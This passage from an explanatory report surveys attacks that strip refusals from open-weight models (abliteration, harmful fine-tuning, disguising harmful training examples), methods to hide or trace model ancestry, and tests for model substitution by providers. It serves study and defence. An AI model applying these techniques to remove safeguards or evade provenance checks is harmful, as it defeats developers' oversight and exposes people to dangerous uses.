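Some developers try to make refusal survive later training. The TAR method simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM instead adjusts the weights so that training on harmful examples also damages the model's general abilities.

Both methods assume that the attacker will train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration, which involves no training and so does not set off SEAM's trap. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on harmful requests from a collection called BeaverTails, and measured general knowledge with MMLU:

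| Version of the model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% | 48.4% |

The harmful-answer rates after the attack are high partly because the team made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. The MMLU scores are for a single edited version. With one version picked at random, the rate for SEAM was 4%. But someone with the file can try the versions on other requests first and pick the best, and when the team did this, that version alone reached 58%.

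TAR held up better on BeaverTails, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 20 points before any attack. Its results on other requests are less clear. On the HarmBench collection, the paper gives TAR's rate after abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an older Llama model. TAR lowered the worst harm score from 0.88 to 0.76, but MMLU-Pro fell from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model stopped answering in the requested format. Few developers would release a model that damaged, and few users would choose it.

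Hossain and colleagues applied seven other defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. After the team tuned Booster's settings, for example, that defence cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Several of these methods were designed for attacks of about that strength, but someone with their own copy of a model has no reason to use so few harmful examples.

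Combining defences helps somewhat. Kuo and colleagues extended TAR by simulating abliteration during training. In a separate test on BeaverTails, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 43% of requests after fine-tuning, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary model. After abliteration, the rates were 67% and 99%. The model still had the dangerous knowledge, so any attack the training had not anticipated might still extract it.

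### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. After pre-training, the developer trains the model further so that it can no longer answer questions about a subject such as dangerous viruses. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on that subject and leaves its activity on other text unchanged.

The knowledge usually comes back quickly. Casper and colleagues conclude that the best methods withstand only "several hundred steps" of adversarial fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights). This figure is their reading of thirteen earlier papers, which used different models and attacks. They relied on tests by independent teams because developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, results that outsiders have not been able to confirm.

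The amount of text used in each training step varies. In O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, 300 steps would use about 10 million tokens, which the same two chips could process in little more than half an hour.

This weakness probably arises because unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it. O'Brien and colleagues took a model protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles that were not chosen to teach it about biological threats. The protection soon stopped working. Those articles could hardly have taught the model so much specialised biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A company could therefore undo the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

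### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can instead keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues listed terms that appear in papers on biological threats and flagged every training document containing at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training data. A milder version used a second program to review flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

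The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but on questions about biological threats they did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They also held up much better under attack. Even when the team fine-tuned them on scientific papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), they remained more resistant than models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not bring the knowledge back.

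This experiment is the source of the often repeated claim that filtering makes models more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after pre-training. The figure compares how much further training each can withstand, so it doesn't mean that a filtered model is ten times safer overall. The experiment used fairly small models and tested them with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

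Even 10,000 steps would cost only about $170, at $5 an hour for each chip. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models (2026)* uses the same price and estimates that a single attack on a model trained without viral proteins would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the test questions and papers they used had cost more than $200,000 to put together. But only one attacker has to pay for the data, because once someone publishes the retrained model, everyone else can copy it for free.

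A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it never learned in training if someone supplies it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. The model may give such an attacker only limited extra help, because they must already have found the right text.

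Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. Models trained on data without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because specialised facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce rude text or follow a criminal's instructions without specialised knowledge. Filtering would also be difficult in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

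Filtering has to be thorough too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training included the full biology collections, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Half of a large collection may still contain most of its facts, because important facts tend to appear many times.

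Later experiments suggest that developers can do better by removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens about medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and it worked better as models grew. With the filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine equally well.

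In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for a model with 1 billion weights, and also trained the model at intervals to get worse at predicting such text. Attackers then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring it up to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data as they did after filtering alone. Nobody has yet reported whether this works in models hundreds of times larger.

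*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) questions whether missing knowledge explains the resistance at all. It reports that changing the unfiltered model's parameterisation (the way the numbers in the file represent the model's calculations) could reproduce the resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model with few resources.

A tiny model with two weights, a and b, shows why parameterisation matters. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a = 1 and b = 1, the output equals the input. The same is true with a = 100 and b = 0.01, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by using them. If a training step adds 0.01 to each weight, the first version multiplies its input by 1.01 × 1.01, or about 1.02, and the second by 100.01 × 0.02, or about 2. The same attack therefore changes the second version much more than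 the first, and it could fail on a model that has all the knowledge the attacker wants.

If the result holds up, part of the tenfold advantage may come from how the filtered model's weights happen to respond to a standard attack. An attacker might then get around it by choosing different training settings. Filtering would still prevent the released model from answering dangerous questions, but developers would have less reason to expect that protection to last.

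### What a developer can test before release

Attackers will modify an open-weight model, so testing only the released version understates the risk. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker would. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match.

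The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's score on a difficult science test did not drop. The team then trained it to do biology research with a web browser, and separately to solve hacking puzzles.

The biology training raised gpt-oss's scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking training hardly helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general problems such as giving up too early or managing time badly. In realistic simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

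OpenAI tested whether an attacker could raise the model to what the company classes as "High" risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached this level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download, and found that another open-weight model already did about as well on most of the biology tests.

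The comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models, because the team had not given those models the same adversarial training. But the team also used a fairly small set of training data and did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which may have hidden some of the danger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a company that considers only how much danger each release adds to that of existing models can approve a long series of small increases that add up to a large one.

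Such a test also covers only the attacks available at the time. Attackers later get better data, cheaper chips and new methods, but the developer cannot change or withdraw the released file. The developer would therefore have to leave a wide margin between the test results and the level it considers unacceptable.

Few developers do even this much. In a review circulating by 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Dombrowski and colleagues found no such tests in the published safety reports of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek in 2025. Companies may run tests without publishing them, but then outsiders cannot judge whether the attacks were serious.

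Researchers also have no agreed set of attacks for testing safeguards, although TamperBench gives developers a common starting point. An attack's result can depend on the training data, the size of each training step and many other settings. Researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against deliberate merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or quantisation. A safeguard that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better method that the tester missed.

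### Do fine-tuning services share the weakness?

Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a separate version on its own machines, and the customer uses that version through the provider's service. Gomes argues that restricting the distribution of weights misses the more fundamental problem, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards wherever a provider offers it. The early attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this, since it used OpenAI's own service.

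Keeping the weights private does not protect a model from harmful fine-tuning, as Gomes says, but the provider of a fine-tuning service controls the whole process. It can inspect the examples and refuse the job, add safety examples during training, and test the new version before the customer uses it. Hossain and colleagues note that defences which work during or after fine-tuning need this kind of central control, so they cannot protect weights that anyone can download.

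The provider can also keep filtering the customer's questions and the model's answers, even if the fine-tuned version no longer refuses anything. If the provider discovers misuse, it can delete that version, close the account and change its checks for everyone else.

Attackers can evade screening by mixing a few harmful examples into a large harmless set, or by disguising harmful ones so that each looks innocent on its own. But having to hide the harmful examples limits what attackers can do. If a provider catches most of them, attackers may be left with something like the weak attack in TamperBench, against which defences such as Booster sometimes worked. Attackers also have to pay for each attempt through an account that the provider can investigate, whereas someone with the file can make thousands of attempts in private.

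These advantages depend on the provider using them. A service that accepts any training data and never checks the results gives attackers much of what they would get from having the weights, though it can still shut them out later. A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning for a model that proves too dangerous.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning an open release first offer fine-tuning through a service, as a trial, and watch what people do with it. The developer would leave the training data unrestricted, since blocking harmful examples would hide what people might do once they had the weights. If the trial went badly, the developer could still keep the model closed.

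## Versions, copies and descendants of a model

Anyone with a model's file can retrain it and publish the result, so a popular open-weight model soon has many versions made by different people. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found more than 320,000 links between a model and its declared parent. Whether two such files count as the same model depends on the definition used.

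Two model files have identical bits if every number in them matches, which anyone can check by comparing hashes. They have the same behaviour if they give the same answers to the same inputs, within some tolerance, since even a single file can produce different text on different chips. They share descent if their weights derive from a common ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent, the opposite of sharing descent, if their training started from separately drawn random weights, even if both learned from the same data.

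These three senses come apart in the hard cases:

| Compared with the original | Identical bits? | Same behaviour? | Shared descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | No | Partly | Yes |
| Merge with another model | No | Partly | Yes, with both parents |
| Copy with its internal units reordered | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes |
| Distilled imitation | No | Roughly | Usually not |
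| New weights under the old name | No | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Reordering the hidden units within a layer changes a model's file but not the function it computes. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the two hidden units of PyTorch's small network produce 0.4863 and 0.1511, and the last layer computes 0.6533 × 0.4863 + 0.3413 × 0.1511 − 0.1112, which is about 0.258. Swapping the two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, only swaps the first two terms of that sum. The answer is still about 0.258, but the file has a new hash. Each block of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 11,008 such units, which can be arranged in any order in the same way.

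A distilled model normally starts from fresh random weights, so it shares no weights with its teacher, however well it imitates the teacher's answers. There are exceptions, such as DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, which Zhu and colleagues class as related to GPT-2 by its weights.

A descendant can also behave less like its parent than an independent model does. Zhu and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of several models with those of Llama 2. CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed from it more than the original LLaMA and Amber did, both of which are independent of Llama 2.

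An engineer checking a download needs to know whether its bits match the original file, while a company choosing a replacement for a model in its product needs to know how the new model behaves. Anyone tracing a flaw or enforcing a licence needs to know whether one model was derived from another, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

### How fixes, flaws and licences travel

When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised copies and 5 were fine-tunes. If IBM found a flaw in Granite and published corrected weights, all 146 files would stay as they were. The makers of the quantised copies could quantise the new version fairly easily, but the makers of the fine-tunes would have to repeat their training on the new base and test the result. The makers of later generations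 would have to wait for them to finish.

Even then, the fix would reach only people who downloaded it. It is hard to know how many copies of a model stay unpatched, because a file on someone's computer sends no data back to its publisher. Old Keras versions with known flaws remain popular, which suggests that the number could be large.

Descendants can inherit undiscovered weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The study found that prompts optimised on a pre-trained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models. An attacker can therefore develop prompts on a public model and use them against a private descendant. A descendant won't always inherit a flaw, because further training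 can weaken it, but investigators can use descent to decide which models to test first.

Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, or about 48,000 cases. Most of the changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the agreement too. When a descendant of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues counted licence labels and did not examine each case, so some of these changes may have had the owner's permission. But a user who reads only the derived model's label may unknowingly break the parent's terms.

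Derived models also tend to have shorter model cards, the pages that describe a model's uses and risks. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The study measured the cards' length, not their safety information, so it doesn't show how many warnings were lost.

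A model's name does not reliably identify its version or ancestry. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 of the chat model Vicuna 7B have the same architecture, but Zhu and colleagues' data show that version 1.5 descends from Llama 2, while version 1.1 is independent of it. An inventory that lists only "Vicuna 7B" therefore does not identify which licence applies or which parent's flaws the model may have inherited. Sometimes there is no version number to record. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, the name went back to meaning an earlier model. Users of an open-weight model can avoid this ambiguity by recording the hash of the file they tested.

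### Testing descent from the weights

The family trees on Hugging Face rely on what uploaders declare, and an uploader may leave out the parent model by mistake or on purpose. Several groups have therefore developed ways to infer a model's descent from the model itself.

Zhu and colleagues use the order of a layer's hidden units. Each unit starts with random weights, so it is a matter of chance which unit comes first in the file, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. A trained model with its units shuffled was therefore exactly as likely to come out of training as the real one. Statisticians call such alternatives exchangeable copies, and an investigator can produce them without training anything. To test whether models A and B are independent, the investigator can:

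1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's units at random and measure again, for 99 shuffled copies.
3. Count the shuffled copies that match B at least as well as the real A does, add 1, and divide by 100.

The result is a p-value. If the models are independent, the order of A's units is unrelated to B, so every value from 0.01 to 1 is equally likely. If B is a fine-tune of A, each unit in B is a slightly changed version of the unit in the same position in A. Shuffling A's units destroys that match, so the real A matches B more closely than all 99 shuffled copies do, and the p-value is 0.01.

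More shuffles would allow smaller values but take longer. A faster version pairs each unit of A with a similar unit of B, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, and checks whether the pairs follow the order in the files. It uses Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within a pair. With four units, r is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in its own position. If units 1 and 2 have changed places, and units 3 and 4 too, r is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. About one random pairing of four units in five does at least that well, but with thousands of units, chance practically never produces such a correlation. The test converts r into a p-value for each block of the network and combines the values from all the blocks.

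The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the 7-billion-weight Llama architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number a computer's standard format can handle at full precision. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose further training had used 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

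### What the p-value means

A p-value here is the probability that two independent models would match at least as well as these two do, not the probability that these two are independent. A tiny value does not show that one developer copied a large share of another's work, nor does it show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. Descent is not necessarily wrongdoing, because the licence may allow it.

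Someone who tests many pairs of models is likely to get false alarms. The 21 models include 141 independent pairs, and a p-value threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of them on average. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights and applied four tests at four points in training. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. A p-value of 0.027 would look suspicious on its own, but it is unremarkable among 16. The p-values for related models are so small that an investigator can set a far stricter threshold and still detect almost all of them.

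The test's p-value is exact only under certain assumptions, but these concern just one of the two models. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore test whether a rival's model derives from it without trusting anything the rival says. A false accusation is then unlikely, but a rival can still avoid detection.

### Hiding a model's ancestry

Someone who has fine-tuned a stolen or restricted model can defeat the shuffle test just by reordering the model's hidden units before publishing it. The model works as before, but its units no longer line up with the parent's.

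Zhu and colleagues' more robust test for whether two models are related relies on the structure of Llama-style blocks. Each hidden unit in such a block has two sets of incoming weights, and the block multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units in one set of weights must reorder them the same way in the other, or the model stops working. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once by their responses through each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The pairings agree for related models, whatever order the units are in.

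This version no longer has a mathematical guarantee, but across the 141 independent pairs its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. To try to defeat the test, the team retrained each of the 32 main feed-forward layers in a descendant of Llama 2 from scratch, one at a time, to imitate the old layer at twice the width. The test still recognised every retrained layer. It can also trace parts of models, and showed which blocks of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

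To avoid the problem of order, Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrix of weights leading out of each block's hidden units by the matrix leading into them. The product sums over all the units, so it stays the same if someone reorders them. It also stays the same if someone doubles the weights into a unit and halves the weights out of it, which is another way to disguise some models.

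Training gives these products a common feature, a strong diagonal, even in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry. A product with the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1) has a diagonal average of 2, which leaves (1, 1) and (0, −1). They then compare what is left, block by block, and average the results into a score that is close to 1 for near copies and close to 0 for unrelated models. On small language models with 30 million weights, they got these scores:

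| Relation to the original | Pairs tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70% | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independent | 21 | 0.003 |

The distilled models scored no higher than unrelated models, so the method detects inherited weights but not imitation. It is useful for tracing a file, but it would not help a developer whose model a rival has distilled.

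The samples are small, but the results on public models agree. Llama 2's official chat version scored 0.995 against the base model and CodeLlama scored 0.336, while seven independent models scored 0.0004 or less. CodeLlama's lower score shows that extensive further training weakens the signal.

An attacker can deliberately lower the similarity score. In one experiment on a small network that was not a language model, an attack lowered the score to the threshold for unrelated models and reduced the network's performance by 1.5%. Getting the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. A thief might well accept a loss of 1.5%, and nobody knows how much performance a large language model would lose. The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it can't compare a model with a pruned version that has fewer layers.

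### Testing descent from the outputs

Investigators often have no access to a suspect model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers, so it also works on a model behind a paid service. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. It avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because nearly every model would continue them the same way.

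Agreement alone proves little, since unrelated models also agree fairly often. The researchers therefore compare the suspect with control models that are certainly not its ancestors. Suppose it agrees with the possible parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 350. The standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its expected random variation:

z = (0.42 − 0.35) / √(2 × 0.385 × 0.615 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

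Here 0.385 is the average of the two rates and 0.615 is 1 − 0.385. A z of 3.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0006. The possible parent has to beat every control in this way, and the threshold gets stricter as the number of controls grows. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. The p-value is below that, so this suspect would count as a descendant.

The group tested over 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the models it named as descendants really were (the precision), and it found 80 to 90% of all true descendants (the recall). On the larger of two test collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test starts to detect real similarities with other causes, such as similar training data, so a low p-value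 can lead an investigator to infer descent where there is none.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision on the larger collection fell below 10%. A medical model will resemble any other medical model more than it resembles four general ones, so a fair test needs controls from the same field.

Li, Zeng and colleagues later ran this test on 176 models in *Witness Overlap* (2026). The test found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs. That is a very good result, but at that rate, screening all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face for descendants of one parent would still produce around 775 false alarms. The rate is uncertain because it comes from a single error.

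Nikolić and colleagues did not check whether their test works against people trying to evade it. Such people could train the model to answer differently on the kinds of prompts the test uses, or add some randomness to its answers. The test might also mistake a distilled model for a descendant, because it measures only behaviour.

### Which model came first

The scores above stay the same if the two models swap places, so they do not show which one is the parent. Li and colleagues identify the parent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

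A model can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for every weight. Fine-tuning moves a model away from its parent, and different fine-tunes usually move in unrelated directions. If the parent is at (0, 0) and its two children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the children form a right angle, which has a cosine of 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are only 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71. A third model from the same family can therefore help show which of two related models is the parent. The parent is probably the one from which the other two models lie in less similar directions.

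This rule was right in 95.3% of decisions on models from 16 families when it used one witness, and in 99.4% when it averaged over all available witnesses. Earlier methods, which rely on differences in the size or spread of the weights, were right in 74 to 77% of decisions on the same models. The rule still worked after the team rounded all the weights in three families to 8 bits. It also usually placed a merged model below the ancestor of the two models that went into it, but could not identify those two.

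The rule can fail when a child has moved much less than the witness. If the child moved a tenth as far as the witness and the cosine between their directions was 0.1, the cosine measured from the child would be 0, and the rule would pick the child as the parent. The "true" answers in the experiment come from what uploaders declared on Hugging Face, which may contain errors. Li and colleagues did not test deliberate tampering. Their method subtracts one model's weights from another's position by position, so reordering the units would probably defeat it.

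Ogawa and colleagues look for the direction without using the weights. They need the probabilities a model gives to particular texts, which some services provide. Fine-tuning on a set of examples raises the probability of those examples, and later descendants keep part of the increase. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B. Going from A to B, only the translation examples become more probable. Going from the base to B, both sets do, and going from B back to A, translation gets worse. For each possible parent and child, the method calculates

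score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, largest loss)

and picks the family tree with the highest total. If mathematics gained 1.2 and translation 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, and nothing else changed, A scores 1.0 as B's parent and the base scores 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so A wins. But the formula has a weakness. If mathematics had gained 2.5, the base would score 1.5 and wrongly beat A.

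The group built 25 small family trees to test the method. With the actual training examples, it found the right parent for 74% of the models. A variant that first identifies the tasks each model has learned, then looks for a parent with exactly one task fewer, reached 84%. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, accuracy fell to 56% for the original method and 50% for the variant. Both methods require the investigator to have every model in the family and to know the original base model and all the fine-tuning tasks. These conditions are realistic for a company auditing a contractor's work, but rarely for a stranger's upload. A provider can also block the test by not revealing probabilities.

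### Watermarks in weights

A developer can prepare for such disputes by planting a watermark, a hidden signal it can later look for in a suspect model's weights or answers. Zhu and colleagues describe an approach by Xu and colleagues (2024) that fine-tunes a model on a secret random string. The owner can then send a suspect model the beginning of the string and check whether it responds as trained. This is in effect a harmless backdoor, and it can reveal more than a test of descent because the secret string is linked to a particular owner.

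The developer has to add a watermark before releasing the model, so watermarks don't help with the many models already in circulation. They may also be lost when someone modifies the model. According to Thakur and Khoury, a 2022 review of watermarks for image classifiers found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning, though Brown and colleagues' watermark for tracing stolen copies survived a short round of fine-tuning.

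### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, publicly claimed that a Korean rival, Upstage, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals between layers. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he found 96.8% similarity in certain sections.

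The accusation could have seriously harmed Upstage, because it was one of five teams in a government project to develop independent Korean models, and the teams had to train their models from scratch. Digital Today reported that one team would drop out after the first evaluation, with results due that month.

Upstage denied the claim and disclosed the model's entire training record at a public session in Seoul on 2 January. Other specialists doubted Ko's argument. Digital Today cites a machine learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao who concluded that Solar did not derive from GLM.

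Sionic AI then re-examined its own evidence in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Ko had compared models using the cosine between two lists of LayerNorm weights. The analysis explains that these weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size, so almost any two models look alike on this measure. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.99, although one goes up exactly where the other goes down. Subtracting each list's average first gives a cosine of −1, which reveals the difference.

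With this correction, the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, scored 0.02 against each of them. INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1.0 against its parent. A comparison with an unrelated model before publication would have exposed the mistake, which is why Nikolić and colleagues include control models in their test.

Asia Business Daily reported the controversy as settled. Sionic AI withdrew its technical argument but did not declare Solar independent. It maintains that LayerNorm weights, which make up less than 0.0002% of such a model, cannot show whether Solar was derived from GLM, and it recommends stronger tests for Solar and other open models. Upstage's training record is separate evidence. A model trained from random weights starts with a very high error that falls over a long run, so a developer who had started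 from GLM would have had to fake that part of the record.

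## Checking which model a remote service runs

Someone who has a model's file can compare its hash with the publisher's, but most people who use large models never have the file. They send a request that names a model, such as GPT-5 or Llama 3.1 70B, to a company's servers and get text back. Nothing in this exchange proves which weights produced the text. The company may run its own model, run someone else's, or only resell access to another service. Any company that handles the request can substitute a different model for the one requested. Researchers call this model substitution.

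A provider can use a cheaper model for every request and keep the difference. It can run the right model but quantise it more heavily than the customer expects, or leave an older version running under the new version's name. It can also send only some requests to a substitute, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calls this dilution. Substituting fewer requests is harder to notice but saves less money. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, sending it 10% of requests saves the provider 8% of its costs, while sending it every request saves 80%.

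Honest providers also run the same weights in different ways. They use different chips and software, which can change the wording of answers. They choose the default temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. A useful test has to distinguish substitution from these differences.

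### Asking the model its name

The simplest test, asking the model what it is, is unreliable because a model cannot inspect its own file. Its answer comes from its training or from the system prompt, where the provider can write any name. An honest provider's model may also give the wrong name if its training text included answers from other chatbots. The version label returned with each answer is no better evidence, because the provider's software fills it in.

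A label may not even identify one consistent service. *The name is not the model*, a June 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, compared two routes to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. Both routes returned the same dated version label, but the model complied with about 27% of 100 harmful requests on one and a few percent on the other. In one set of measurements under that label, compliance also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days. The weights may have been identical throughout, with different system prompts or settings. The post covers only one model, and answers to the same request varied a lot between runs, but a safety test of one route would have been a poor guide to the other.

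### Comparing samples of answers

A better test compares many answers from the service with answers from a copy of the model known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collect about ten answers to each from the service.
2. Generate the same number of answers from the published weights.
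3. For every two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Add the average match among the genuine answers to the average match among the service's answers, and subtract twice the average match between the two groups.
5. Repeat the calculation with two groups of genuine answers to find out how large the result can be by chance.

If the service runs the model in the same way as the reference copy, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the reference copy match at 10% of positions, two from the service match at 13%, and one from each match at 10%. The distance is then 0.10 + 0.13 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.03.

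In trials with known changes, such as quantisation, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% with 250 answers from each side. When the test compared characters, as it must if a service returns only text, it detected every swap between unrelated models. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect, and the test detected the difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

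In summer 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider), covering four Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers inconsistent with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. These were all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. Only Fireworks and Together AI had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Together's endpoints all passed, and the paper notes that its co-author Percy Liang co-founded that company.

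The audit does not show that any of the five companies whose endpoints failed had swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the genuine model's, and three continuations of one passage all gave the same publisher and year. A lower temperature could have caused this even if Perplexity was running the genuine weights, although the team had requested the standard setting. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from the genuine model, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a large distance does not prove that a different model is running.

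### Unofficial resellers

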